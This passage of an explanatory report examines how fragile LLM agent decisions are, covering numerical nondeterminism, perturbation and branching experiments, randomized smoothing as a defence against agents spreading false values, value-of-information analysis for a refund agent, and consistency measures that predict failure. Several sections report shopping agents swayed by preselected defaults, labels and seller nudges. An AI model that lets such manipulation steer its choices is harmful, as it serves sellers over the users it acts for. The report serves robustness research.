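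Such small rates add up over a long reply. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gives a simple model of this for different types of graphics processor. A token flips if the hardware shifts the gap between the top two scores by more than the margin, and in the right direction. If half of all shifts are in that direction, the chance of a flip at each step is

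p = ½ × P(margin < size of the shift),

and the chance that a reply of L tokens diverges somewhere is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p at 0.5 percent, a 200-token reply would diverge 63 percent of the time. The average margin matters little here, because nearly all the flips come from the few steps that are almost tied.

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared the replies of six models with up to 7 billion parameters when run in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and the more precise FP16. Depending on the model and task, 49 to 100 percent of the replies differed. With TinyLlama 1.1B, 59 of 100 replies to school maths problems diverged, 30 of them at an exact tie for the highest-scoring token.

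After a flip, the model computes every later score from a different text, so the two replies can become very different. The diverging TinyLlama replies differed in length by up to 236 tokens. On the same kind of problem, 19 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

Agents have more opportunities to diverge, because a different tool call also brings back different information. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents built on three models ten times on each of 500 tasks. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the agents then pursued different solutions. At temperature zero, one agent built on Qwen3-32B solved between 19.8 and 25.2 percent of the tasks, depending on the run.

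### Pushing a committee towards the boundary

These studies observe flips where they occur, but Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) caused them deliberately in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*. Five agents, all running Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding, discussed three designs for universal health coverage for 20 rounds. Each agent read what the others had written before the committee reached a final decision.

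Shimao and Khern-am-nuai first replayed parts of the discussion without changing anything. All 1,280 replays matched the original token for token, so any later difference had to come from their intervention. They then chose low-margin and high-margin tokens from five of the agents' messages. At each token, they shifted the model's internal state (the long list of numbers from which it computes the scores) and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens.

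The text branched in 604 of 5,120 low-margin trials (11.8 percent) and in none of 2,560 high-margin trials. The low-margin results depend heavily on the size of the push, as their totals imply:

| Size of push, relative to the internal state | Low-margin trials that branched |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 640 |
| 0.1% to 10% (five sizes) | 142 of 3,200 (4%) |
| 30% | 128 of 640 (20%) |
| 100% | 334 of 640 (52%) |

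More than three-quarters of the branches came from the two largest pushes. A push as large as the internal state never changed the text at a high-margin token. In a repeat with five other policy questions, three high-margin trials did branch, but only at the largest push size.

The direction of the push also mattered. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai calculated which direction would shrink the margin fastest, then compared equal pushes in that direction and the opposite one. The text branched in 43.3 percent of trials when they pushed towards the boundary and in 2.5 percent when they pushed away from it. Basic calculus predicts such a difference, and the experiment confirms that it persists through the rest of the computation. This is good evidence that crossing the boundary causes the branches.

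Fifteen of the low-margin branches were run to the end to see whether the committee's decision would change. The wording differed in all 15, but the final decision changed in only three. In one other branch, the agents' stated preferences changed but the decision did not.

None of these percentages estimates how often an agent's decisions would flip in real use. The pushes don't imitate rounding errors or any other natural disturbance, and the 11.8 percent depends on the mix of push sizes. The 15 continuations all started from branches that the researchers had produced and selected, so three in 15 isn't a rate for branches in general. An estimate for real use would need the size of natural disturbances, the share of steps they flip and the share of those flips that change a decision. For batching, Chu and colleagues measured the share of steps that flip, but not the share of those flips that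 change a decision. The committee experiment had no single agent for comparison, so it can't show whether discussion makes the problem worse.

### What rounding does near a tie

*Numerical Instability and Chaos* examines much smaller disturbances, in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B. It finds three regimes, which depend on how much the numbers representing the prompt are changed. The smallest changes disappear in rounding, and the output stays identical to the last bit. Above a threshold that varies with the input, rounding errors grow from layer to layer and dominate the result. With larger changes, the effect of the change outweighs the rounding errors, and the model responds much as its equations predict. More precise number formats shift the boundaries between the regimes but don't remove them.

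To study ties, the researchers altered the internal representation of the prompt "The capital of France is", which normally has one clear top token, until two tokens were almost tied. They then tried a fine grid of further changes, none larger than a hundred-millionth in either direction. The top token differed between neighbouring points about 16 percent of the time, and the grid broke up into roughly 800 separate patches. A straight boundary through the same grid would separate fewer than 1 percent of neighbours. This close to a tie, the boundary is so ragged that the distance to it doesn't mean much.

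On ordinary prompts, the margins averaged between 0.5 and 1, and tiny changes barely moved them. The ragged zone therefore matters only for tokens that are already almost tied. The paper also attributes failure rates of 23 to 31 percent in other researchers' multi-agent systems to numerical instability, but it doesn't test that explanation.

### Mapping the boundary between whole replies

A token margin covers one step, whereas an action usually takes many. *Decision Potential Surface* therefore defines a boundary between complete replies. For a prompt x, let y₁ and y₂ be the two most probable replies. The decision potential is

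Φ(x) = [ln P(y₁ | x) − ln P(y₂ | x)]².

The margin is zero exactly when a prompt's two most probable replies are tied, and the boundary consists of all such prompts. Nobody can check every possible reply, since an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has about 10^169,790 of them, so the method samples a manageable number and compares the two most probable replies in the sample.

The approximation is still rough. With 10,000 samples per prompt from Llama 3.2 1B, the error was below 64 about 90 percent of the time, measured against an estimate from 20,000 samples. Because the potential is a square, an error of 64 could make an exact tie look like a gap of 8 nats, with one reply about 3,000 times as probable as the other. Long replies are even harder because each text has a tiny probability, so the paper suggests going back to single tokens for them.

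The two most probable replies may also mean the same thing. On harmful requests, models trained to refuse had lower potentials than their untrained versions, so their top two replies were closer to a tie. The paper interprets this as a broad region that favours refusal. If so, many of these near-ties may be between two wordings of a refusal, and flipping between them would do no harm. A map for the refund agent would have to add up the probabilities of all replies that lead to the same action.

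### A guaranteed radius

Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee instead of a map. The tester adds random noise to the input many times, runs the agent on each noisy version and takes the most common decision. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, adapt the method from work on image-style classifiers by Cohen and colleagues. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the most common decision has a probability of at least p₁, and the runner-up has a probability of at most p₂. The most common decision then stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

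r = (σ/2) × [z(p₁) − z(p₂)],

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

For example, the tester could add noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the fraud-checking tool's figure of 0.93. If the refund agent pays in at least 85 percent of the noisy runs and asks in the rest, then z(0.85) = 1.04, z(0.15) = −1.04 and r is about 0.021. It would still pay in most noisy runs if the tool's original figure were anywhere from about 0.91 to 0.95.

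The guarantee works because the noisy versions of two similar inputs overlap. If the tool's figure fell by 0.01, many of the noisy figures would also have been possible before, so the agent's payment rate would fall to about 70 percent at worst. At a distance of 0.021, the worst case reaches 50 percent and the guarantee no longer holds.

It applies only under certain conditions:

- The agent must act on the majority decision over many noisy runs. A single run on the original input has no guarantee.
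- The tester needs reliable limits on the probabilities. If all 20 noisy runs end in payment, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is above 86 percent, which gives a radius of about 1.1σ. With 1,000 payments in 1,000 runs, the radius is about 2.7σ.
- The input must consist of numbers, and the distance between two inputs must reflect how much they differ in ways that matter.

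The last condition is hardest to meet for text, because a tester can't add a number like 0.02 to a word like "refund". A tester could add noise to the numbers that represent each word inside the model, but a small change in those numbers may not be a small change in meaning. Inserting "not" in a policy is a tiny edit that should reverse some decisions, while a complete rewrite of a complaint may leave every fact unchanged. A tester could also delete or replace words at random, but the formula above would no longer apply.

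Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by having their agents work with numbers. Ten agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo each held a value between 0 and 1 and tried to agree on one, while some of them spread false values. Smoothing cut the honest agents' average deviation from 0.125 to 0.013. This suggests that smoothing is a useful defence, but Hu and colleagues reported no guaranteed radii for the simulation. Their agents also averaged the noisy answers after discarding the extremes, whereas the formula applies to the most common decision.

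### From token margin to decision margin

A narrow token margin is some evidence that a decision is fragile. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) studied agents whose models kept training while they worked, and found that the changes in their actions were concentrated in low-margin decisions. However, a decision can be stable despite a narrow margin or fragile despite a wide one.

Many near-ties are between interchangeable words. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B in the two number formats to write short programs, only 26 percent of the program pairs matched token for token, but in 98 percent of pairs both programs passed their tests or both failed. A low margin therefore produces many false alarms. Chu and colleagues had to recheck about 19 percent of steps to catch every batching flip in Llama 3.1 8B, although only around half a percent of steps flipped.

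Widening the margin between a model's top two scores may not improve its decisions much. Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, trained a model to do this on school maths problems. Token flips fell by 35 percent, but accuracy also fell, by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Such training could also make a refund agent repeat the same wrong decision more consistently.

Conversely, the margin at the action token can be wide even when the decision varies between runs, because the agent's reasoning may already have settled the action. If the agent decides to pay in 85 of 100 runs and to ask in 12, the margin at the tool's name could still be wide in every one of them.

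One improvement is to measure the margin between actions instead of tokens. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, did this for Qwen3-8B in a simulated shop. At each decision point, they calculated the probability of calling each of 16 tools and of replying to the customer. With correct information, the probabilities were typically about as concentrated as if one action had a probability of 99.9 percent.

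When Xu, Pedersen and colleagues changed an order's status to a false but permitted value, two choices that had been nearly certain no longer had a clear leading action. The leading action changed in six of the 20 cases where the model had been less certain to begin with. A wide margin protects a choice from rounding errors, but a false order status can change the scores by far more than rounding does.

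Many commercial services return no token scores, or only the highest few, so these methods work mainly on open models. For closed models, testers have to rely on repeated runs, which can easily miss rare actions. If an agent wrongly refuses a claim 3 percent of the time, a 20-run test will miss the error more than half the time.

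## What a fragile decision costs and when to gather more information

A decision can be fragile without costing the company anything extra. When a claim has a 0.90 chance of being valid, paying and asking both cost $20 on average, so an agent that switches between them with every rewording loses nothing on average, provided the stated costs and the probability are right. To judge whether a close decision deserves attention, a company needs to know how much a wrong choice would lose and the value of gathering more information first.

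### Why flips near the boundary are usually cheap

The agent in the earlier sweep switched from asking to paying at 0.86 instead of 0.90. To see what that error costs, suppose a company receives many claims whose chances of being valid are spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.00:

| Agent pays above | Average cost per claim | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (the correct threshold) | $15.00 | none |
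| 0.88 | $15.20 | $0.20 |
| 0.86 | $15.80 | $0.80 |
| 0.80 (it pays every claim) | $20.00 | $5.00 |

The agent mishandles one claim in five when its threshold is 0.86, but it spends only about 5 percent more than it should. Doubling the error in the threshold quadruples the extra cost, because the agent mishandles twice as many claims and each mistake costs twice as much on average. A small error therefore adds almost nothing to the cost.

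Decision analysts call this a flat maximum, because a graph of expected value against the threshold is almost level around its peak. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, found it in experiments that paid people for correct judgments, such as whether a faint signal was present. Large shifts in the cutoff for saying "yes" hardly changed a person's expected earnings. Psychologists had used such payments to show people how to trade one kind of error against another, and von Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded that payments guide people poorly, because people lose so little by ignoring them. They remark that researchers had rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

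The same holds for scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities. One common rule sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is valid and 0 if it isn't. For a claim with a 0.93 chance of being valid, an agent's expected penalty is 0.0651 if it says 0.93 and 0.0676 if it says 0.88. Training a refund agent on this penalty would give it little incentive to correct the five-point error, even though the error moves the claim across the threshold.

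The result applies only to flips caused by moderate shifts in a threshold. In the base case, a flip from paying to refusing still wastes $265, because the claim is far from the boundary between those two actions.

### When a near-tie is expensive

This reassurance depends on the agent's probability and loss estimates being accurate. Suppose the agent gives a claim a 0.90 chance of being valid, which makes paying and asking equally costly by its figures. If an invalid payment loses $350 instead of $200, paying costs $35 on average, which is $15 more than asking. If the loss is right but the true chance is 0.85, paying costs $10 more than asking. With both errors, it costs $32.50 more. The agent's own figures show a tie in all three cases.

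Expected cost can also overlook whether an outcome is reversible. If the agent sends a claim to the reviewer today, the company can still pay it tomorrow, but it may never recover a payment to a fraudster. When new evidence might arrive in the meantime, asking the reviewer lets the company decide later with more information, and the $20 price doesn't include that benefit. Expected cost also treats a certain loss of $20 as equal to a 10 percent chance of losing $200. That is reasonable for a company that handles thousands of refunds, but not for a decision where the bad outcome would bankrupt the company.

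Flips that each cost little can also add up if they all go the same way, because they can change the costs and probabilities that made each flip look harmless. An agent that wavers at random on claims near 0.90 sends some to the reviewer and pays others, and the average cost stays about the same. But if a new form makes the agent send all of them to the reviewer, the reviewer may fall behind, and an hour of the reviewer's time then costs more. If a certain phrase makes the agent pay, fraudsters may start to use it, and claims that contain it become less likely to be valid.

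When agents shop online, their choices can shift together. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to a simulated supermarket to buy food for a dinner with friends. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and chose one of two products in each of six categories. The shop preselected one product in some runs and labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in others. The researchers promoted each product to half of the agents, so agents that ignored the promotion would pick the promoted product 50 percent of the time. With reasoning switched off, agents picked the preselected product about 92 percent of the time and the labelled product about 96 percent of the time.

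The user had stated no preference, so which product the agent chose may have mattered little to them, and high customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose something. But the same shift would nearly double a seller's sales to agents, which gives sellers a reason to look for whatever sways agents. Chicago Booth's *The Quiet Rewrite* describes how Ethayarajh and Frey studied more than 6 million listings on Etsy, an online marketplace, and measured how much particular words made an agent's selections more predictable. The effects were strong in generic consumer categories but not statistically significant for art and collectibles or for books and music.

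### What it is worth to know

The value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing, is an idea that goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, give Howard's definition as the difference between the best expected result a decision-maker can achieve with an observation and the best without it. For a decision about costs, this means

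value of information = lowest expected cost without it − average lowest expected cost with it.

Suppose a bet pays $1 for correctly calling a fair coin that has already landed under a cup. Guessing without looking earns 50 cents on average. Looking first raises that to $1, so the look is worth 50 cents.

The refund agent doesn't know whether the claim is valid. Without a reviewer, its best action in the base case is to pay, at an expected cost of $14. With perfect information, it would pay valid claims, refuse invalid ones and lose nothing, so that information is worth $14. The reviewer is always right but costs $20, so the agent should pay the claim without asking. If the probability that the claim is valid is 0.90, the information is worth $20, and paying and asking are equally good. Below 0.90, the information is worth more than the reviewer costs, until the claim is so doubtful that refusing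 it outright is cheaper than asking.

Perfect knowledge is worth most, at $120, when the claim has a 0.40 chance of being valid. At that probability, paying and refusing have the same expected cost, so flipping between them loses no money on average. But either choice costs $120 more on average than deciding with perfect knowledge, so an agent that wavers over such a claim needs to find out whether it is valid rather than just decide more consistently.

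In *Efficient Value of Information Computation*, Shachter (1999) calls this calculation one of the most useful techniques for sensitivity analysis. An analyst who has estimated the probabilities and costs can repeat it for other unknowns without new estimates. Each unknown must be something that the agent could observe before it acts and that its action doesn't influence. For example, the refund agent can check a delivery record, but it can't find out whether the customer will complain about a refusal it hasn't made.

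Most checks are imperfect, and their value depends on what the agent can do with the result. Suppose a delivery-record lookup flags 80 percent of invalid claims and 10 percent of valid ones. In the base case, it will flag about 15 percent of claims, and a flagged claim has a 0.62 chance of being valid. If the agent could only pay or refuse, it should still pay flagged claims, because paying has an expected cost of $75 and refusing $187. The lookup would be worth nothing because it would never change the agent's action. If the agent can also send flagged claims to the reviewer, the average cost per claim falls from $14 to $5.78, so the lookup is worth $8.22. The agent should then run the lookup on every such claim if it costs less than $8.22, although sending every claim to the reviewer would waste money.

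### Pricing each uncertain input

The same method can put a dollar value on knowing each input in the refund tornado diagram. For simplicity, this example assumes that the two ends of each range are equally likely, so the loss from an invalid payment is either $50 or $350. At $50, the agent should pay, as it would have done anyway. At $350, asking is $4.50 cheaper, so knowing the loss saves $4.50 half of the time and is worth $2.25. If the chance of validity turns out to be 0.89, asking saves $2, so knowing that chance is worth $1. Knowing the reviewer's cost is worth nothing, because paying is cheaper than asking at both $15 and $25.

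The assumption about the ends of the ranges has a large effect on these prices:

| Input | Swing in the tornado | Ends equally likely | Every value in the range equally likely | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss from an invalid payment | $21 | $2.25 | $0.48 | $1.11 |
| Chance that the claim is valid | $16 | $1.00 | $0.13 | $0.56 |
| Cost of the reviewer's time | $10 | $0 | $0 | $0.10 |

With the bell curve, the ends of the range are the 10th and 90th percentiles, so values beyond them are possible, and even the reviewer's cost could change the decision. The ranking is the same in every column. The reviewer's cost looked about half as important as the loss in the tornado diagram, but it has little or no value of information.

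Learning the chance that the claim is valid is worth $1.00, whereas learning whether it is valid is worth $14. With a better fraud model, the agent might learn that the chance is 0.89 rather than 0.93, but it still wouldn't know whether the claim is valid.

The value of learning two inputs together can differ from the sum of their separate values. If each input is equally likely to be at either end of its range and the inputs are independent, learning both the loss and the chance of validity is worth about $4.63, while the values of learning each alone add up to $3.25. Learning both is worth more because a high loss does the most damage when the claim is also doubtful, and identifying those cases requires knowing both figures.

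The value of an answer also depends on how often the company can reuse it. If the average loss is the same for 10,000 similar claims a year, finding it out once is worth up to $22,500, which may pay for a thorough study of past refunds. A better estimate of one claim's validity helps only with that claim. These calculations apply decision analysis to agents, but nobody seems to have published a list of what better information about each of a working agent's inputs would be worth.

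### Why closeness to a threshold misleads

Felli and Hazen (1998) argue in *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* that measures based on how close a decision is to changing, or on the probability that it would change, can "dramatically" overstate sensitivity. These measures, like flip rates, leave out how much better the new decision would be, and the improvement is often very small.

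Felli and Hazen (1999), in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis*, show that the value of information combines both considerations:

value of information = probability that the best choice changes × average gain when it does.

In the refund example, the loss is ½ × $4.50 = $2.25. They summarise the key question as "How likely and with what effect?"

Felli and Hazen tested the argument on a published analysis of treatments for a throat cancer. The best treatment was surgery followed by radiation, with an expected benefit of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of life. The original analysts had varied the inputs and judged the choice of treatment sensitive to five of them, especially to how much the combined treatment improved disease-free survival. Felli and Hazen assigned a probability distribution to each uncertain input and used simulation to calculate how much knowing its true value would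 add to the expected benefit. Knowing all the uncertain inputs would add about 6 weeks. Knowing any one of the five that the analysts had flagged would add less than 1.2 percent of the 108 weeks, or about 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single input to know was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the analysts had not flagged.

This is a strong argument for measuring how much a flip matters, though the numbers are less certain than they look. Felli and Hazen had to choose the distributions themselves, based on the ranges and comments in the original analysis. They also accept that only the decision-maker can judge how large a gain must be to be significant, and a patient might value an extra week of life.

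Value of information can also be wrong when the estimates behind it are biased. For example, a refund agent that is overconfident by five points will undervalue perfect knowledge of the claim by $10. Closeness to the threshold helps here because it shows how small an error in the estimates could change the answer, although it doesn't show what that error would cost.

### An agent that prices its questions

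Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the definition into a procedure that a language model can follow during a conversation. At each turn, the program does the following:

1. The model lists a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
2. It assigns a probability to each thing the user might want or, in a diagnosis, to each disease the patient might have.
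3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and estimates the probabilities again as if it had received that answer.
4. The program calculates how good the best action would be after each answer, averages the results, and subtracts both the value of acting now and the cost of asking.
5. If the highest result is positive, the agent asks that question. Otherwise, it acts.

In symbols, let b be the model's current probabilities, b_y its probabilities after answer y, V the expected value of the best action, and c the cost of a question. The net value of question q is

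net value(q) = Σ P(y | q) × V(b_y) − V(b) − c,

where the sum runs over the possible answers.

Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing which of 100 animals a player had in mind, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and buying a product in a simulated web shop based on a vague request. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal guess. They compared the method with asking no questions, asking a fixed number, telling the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

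Two games show why confidence alone is a poor guide to when to stop asking questions. In the animal game, the method stopped after 8 questions with the right answer, at only 55 percent confidence, because another question was worth no more than the penalty for asking it. Under a rule that required 90 percent confidence, the game went on to question 17. In the diagnosis game, the same rule led to stopping after 9 questions with the wrong disease. The model was 90 percent confident, but so much depended on the diagnosis that another question was still worth 0.70 points, against a penalty of only 0.05.

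Dong and colleagues report that the method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions, although they had tuned the baselines to each task and cost, and the method needed no tuning. The exceptions are informative. When they varied the cost of a question for Gemini on the animal and medical games, the method lost at the two highest costs:

| Cost per question | Best baseline | Value of information |
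|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 | −0.96 |

At a question cost of 0.20, the best policy was to ask nothing. The method scored below zero, so its questions cost more than the answers gained. It may have overestimated how much the answers would help. The largest gain, 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05, is also uncertain, because the detailed results for the same model, games and cost show a lead of only 0.26. The method also lost narrowly in a few of the detailed results. With GPT-4.1 and the lowest question cost, it scored 14.14 on the two games, while asking a fixed number of questions scored 14.40. Except when questions are expensive, the method does about as well as a well-tuned rule and doesn't need tuning.

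The calculation is only as accurate as its probabilities, and the model supplies both the beliefs about the user and the predicted answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where errors do more harm.

The procedure also looks only one question ahead. Suppose the refund agent needs an order number before it can look up a delivery. The number alone wouldn't change its decision, so the procedure would assign zero value to asking for it, and the agent would never look up the delivery. The procedure also treats every question as equally burdensome, although a tenth question probably annoys a customer more than the first.

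### How agents buy information when left to themselves

Without such a procedure, models don't reliably ask the right number of questions. When Dong and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to ask as needed, it asked about 18 questions per animal and identified 68 percent of them. The value-of-information method identified 76 percent with about 12 questions. On flights, GPT-4.1 asked too few questions, about one for every two users, and scored 0.20, while the method asked about three for every two users and scored 0.36.

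Cherep and colleagues more directly tested how models buy information, using a game that psychologists had already given to people. The player sees a table in which each column is a basket and each row a type of prize, with all the numbers hidden. The player usually loses 2 points for each number revealed, then picks a basket and earns the value of its prizes. The researchers gave the game to 14 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, as a text table with tools for revealing numbers and choosing baskets.

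Some models bought far too much information and others almost none. GPT-4o Mini often uncovered whole rows or columns, while GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely revealed anything. In one version of the game, they averaged 143 and 146 points, less than the 150 expected from picking at random. People averaged 161 and GPT-5 averaged 167, while the best possible average was about 184.

Models could also start with less important information because it took fewer points to reveal. In another version, revealing a number took 1 point in one row and 3 points in the others. Starting with the 1-point row makes sense if its prize counts most towards the score. When it did, 94 percent of people started there, and when it didn't, 57 percent did. Several models usually started there even when another row mattered more. GPT-4o did so 83 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 91 percent and GPT-5 Mini 95 percent. A refund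 agent with the same habit might run a free but uninformative check on every claim before looking at the delivery record.

Cherep and colleagues also added defaults and suggestions. When the game offered a default basket, people chose that basket 88 percent of the time, up from 51 percent, and four models, including GPT-4o and o3 Mini, chose it every time. The default came from a simple rule that usually picked a good basket, so nearly all the models then earned as much as people or slightly more. Earnings alone would not have shown that some models accepted the default without checking it. Suggestions were more revealing because the game chose the suggested basket at random. People accepted 35 percent of suggestions made at the start and 25 percent of those made after a first choice. Many models accepted between 42 and 77 percent of the late ones. o3 Mini accepted too many early suggestions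 but only 7 percent of late ones, although the timing did not affect how good the suggested basket was.

The strongest models did much better. GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not differ significantly from people in how often they followed defaults or suggestions. But people follow defaults too, so these models were still open to influence. The game is also far simpler than most office work. A more realistic test by the MIT Media Lab, with 17 models and more than 80,000 trials in a web shop, also found that product order, ratings, prices and nudges swayed agents far more than people.

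The improvement depended on reasoning. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 took the default 99 percent of the time. More reasoning lowered that figure, but the low setting cost nearly 30 times as much as the minimal one, and the medium setting about 100 times as much. Like any other information, extra reasoning is worth buying if it saves more than it costs. If it adds 5 cents to the cost of each refund claim and prevents a $10 mistake on one claim in a hundred, it saves an average of 10 cents per claim, twice what it costs.

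More reasoning does not protect an agent from every influence. In the supermarket experiment, Halimeh and colleagues found that high reasoning effort reduced the choice of preselected products from about 92 to 86 percent but raised the choice of products with the satisfaction label from about 96 to 98 percent. The effects differed greatly between models. Reasoning cut Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84 to 48 percent, about the rate expected by chance, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's choice of products with the label from 91 to 99 percent. Before paying for extra reasoning on every claim, a company would therefore need to measure whether it prevents the flips that cost the company money.

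## Whether fragility predicts failure

A company might use fragility as a warning, so that people check the decisions that flip easily and leave the rest to the agent. This helps only if fragile decisions are wrong more often. There is decent evidence that an agent that makes inconsistent decisions on a task is more likely to fail that task. There is much less evidence that its fragility scores on one set of tasks predict its failures on another, and hardly any that they predict failures in real use.

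Most of the research measures repeatability rather than flips caused by a change in wording or facts. The two are only loosely related. In Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's exam-question experiment, a model's uncertainty correlated only modestly with the size of its flips.

### Disagreement and error on the same task

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents built on four models. Each agent attempted the same 200 questions ten times, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions came from HotpotQA, where each answer requires combining facts from two of ten paragraphs. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or submit an answer. Mehta counted the distinct sequences of actions in each set of ten runs, and called a question "consistent" for a model if there were at most two and "inconsistent" if there were at least four.

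| Model | Accuracy on consistent questions | Accuracy on inconsistent questions | AUROC | Share of errors that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | 0.78 | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.69 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.62 | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.71 | 25% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a warning score separates failures from successes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The warning score was the number of action sequences for Gemini and the spread of final answers for the other models. Mehta reports the better score for each model, chosen on the same data used to calculate the AUROCs, so these AUROCs are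 probably a little too high.

Difficulty explains part of the link, because a hard question can make an agent both less consistent and less accurate. A company that already knows which claims are hard would learn less from rerunning them. Mehta used the average accuracy of all four models to measure difficulty. Among the 132 easy questions, the accuracy gap between questions a model handled consistently and those it handled inconsistently was 16.5 percentage points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama, 6.8 for GPT-5 and zero for Claude. With difficulty held constant across all 200 questions, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude.

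Mehta suggests that Claude was so often right and consistent that little variation was left to explain. The correction for difficulty may also go too far. Each model's own accuracy makes up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so holding difficulty constant removes some of the variation in failure that the test is meant to predict.

Checking for disagreement misses consistent errors, which occurred on 5.5 to 10 percent of all questions, depending on the model. They made up 61 percent of Claude's errors and 25 percent of Llama's, so the check would miss a larger share of errors from Claude, the more repeatable agent. Some apparent errors were scoring mistakes. On the hardest questions, models were consistent in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of them wrong. The one person who checked those 52 answers judged about 30 percent of them right, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the answer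 key had "Pasek & Paul".

Running an agent more times can't correct an error it makes every time. When Mehta took the majority answer from three runs, accuracy rose by at most 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed worked better for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, which were right on 87 to 88 percent of the accepted answers, up from 74 to 82 percent on single runs. But this left 38 to 46 percent of the questions unanswered, and about one in eight of the accepted answers was still wrong. Gemini's accuracy rose only from 72.2 to 73.4 percent. Variation in its action sequences had predicted failure better than variation in its answers, which suggests that its failed runs often took different routes to the same wrong answer.

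Yagubyan found a similar gap in a study of office tasks, but the correlation between the similarity of tool sequences and correctness was 0.32, so similarity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in correctness. Yagubyan also found that 60 percent of divergences began in the first two steps, and proposes flagging any run whose first two tool calls differ from a reference run. Mehta's results give reason to doubt this proposal, because agreement at the second step predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. Such a check would flag many agents that take an unusual route, but it might not catch many failures.

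### The same measures on other benchmarks

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, retested these measures with GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B. The agents did household chores in a text-based simulation (ALFWorld), operated simulated apps (AppWorld) and bought products that matched a description (WebShop). Each agent attempted every task ten times, and a task counted as a success if at least half of the runs succeeded. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

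| Warning score | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of action sequences (Mehta) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Similarity of tool sequences (Yagubyan) | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of tool arguments (Yagubyan) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Agreement in matching situations (Ma and colleagues) | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

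Mehta's count of distinct action sequences predicted failure no better than guessing on AppWorld. One likely reason is that a single extra action makes a sequence count as new, so almost every long run looks unique. Yagubyan had found variation in arguments harmless, but here it predicted failure better than variation in tools did. In ALFWorld, "go to" made up 41 to 60 percent of the steps, and the destination was an argument. In a refund system, the verdict may also be an argument.

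The results for stated confidence also conflict. Stated confidence beat the older consistency measures here, but in Mehta's comparison on 100 questions, it scored 0.48 to 0.55, while disagreement scored 0.65 to 0.74. Asking an agent for its confidence takes far less computation than running it ten times, so a company should try both on its own tasks.

The measure that Ma and colleagues propose compares actions only where runs have reached the same situation. For a situation v that nᵥ runs reach, let Sᵥ be the share of pairs of runs that take the same action there, or zero if only one run reaches it. The overall score is

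S = Σ nᵥSᵥ / total number of actions in all runs.

In one chore, five runs began by looking around and the other five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 matched, so Sᵥ was 0.44. All ten runs later reached another countertop and acted identically from then on. A single score for the whole task would not have shown that the runs disagreed only during the search at the start.

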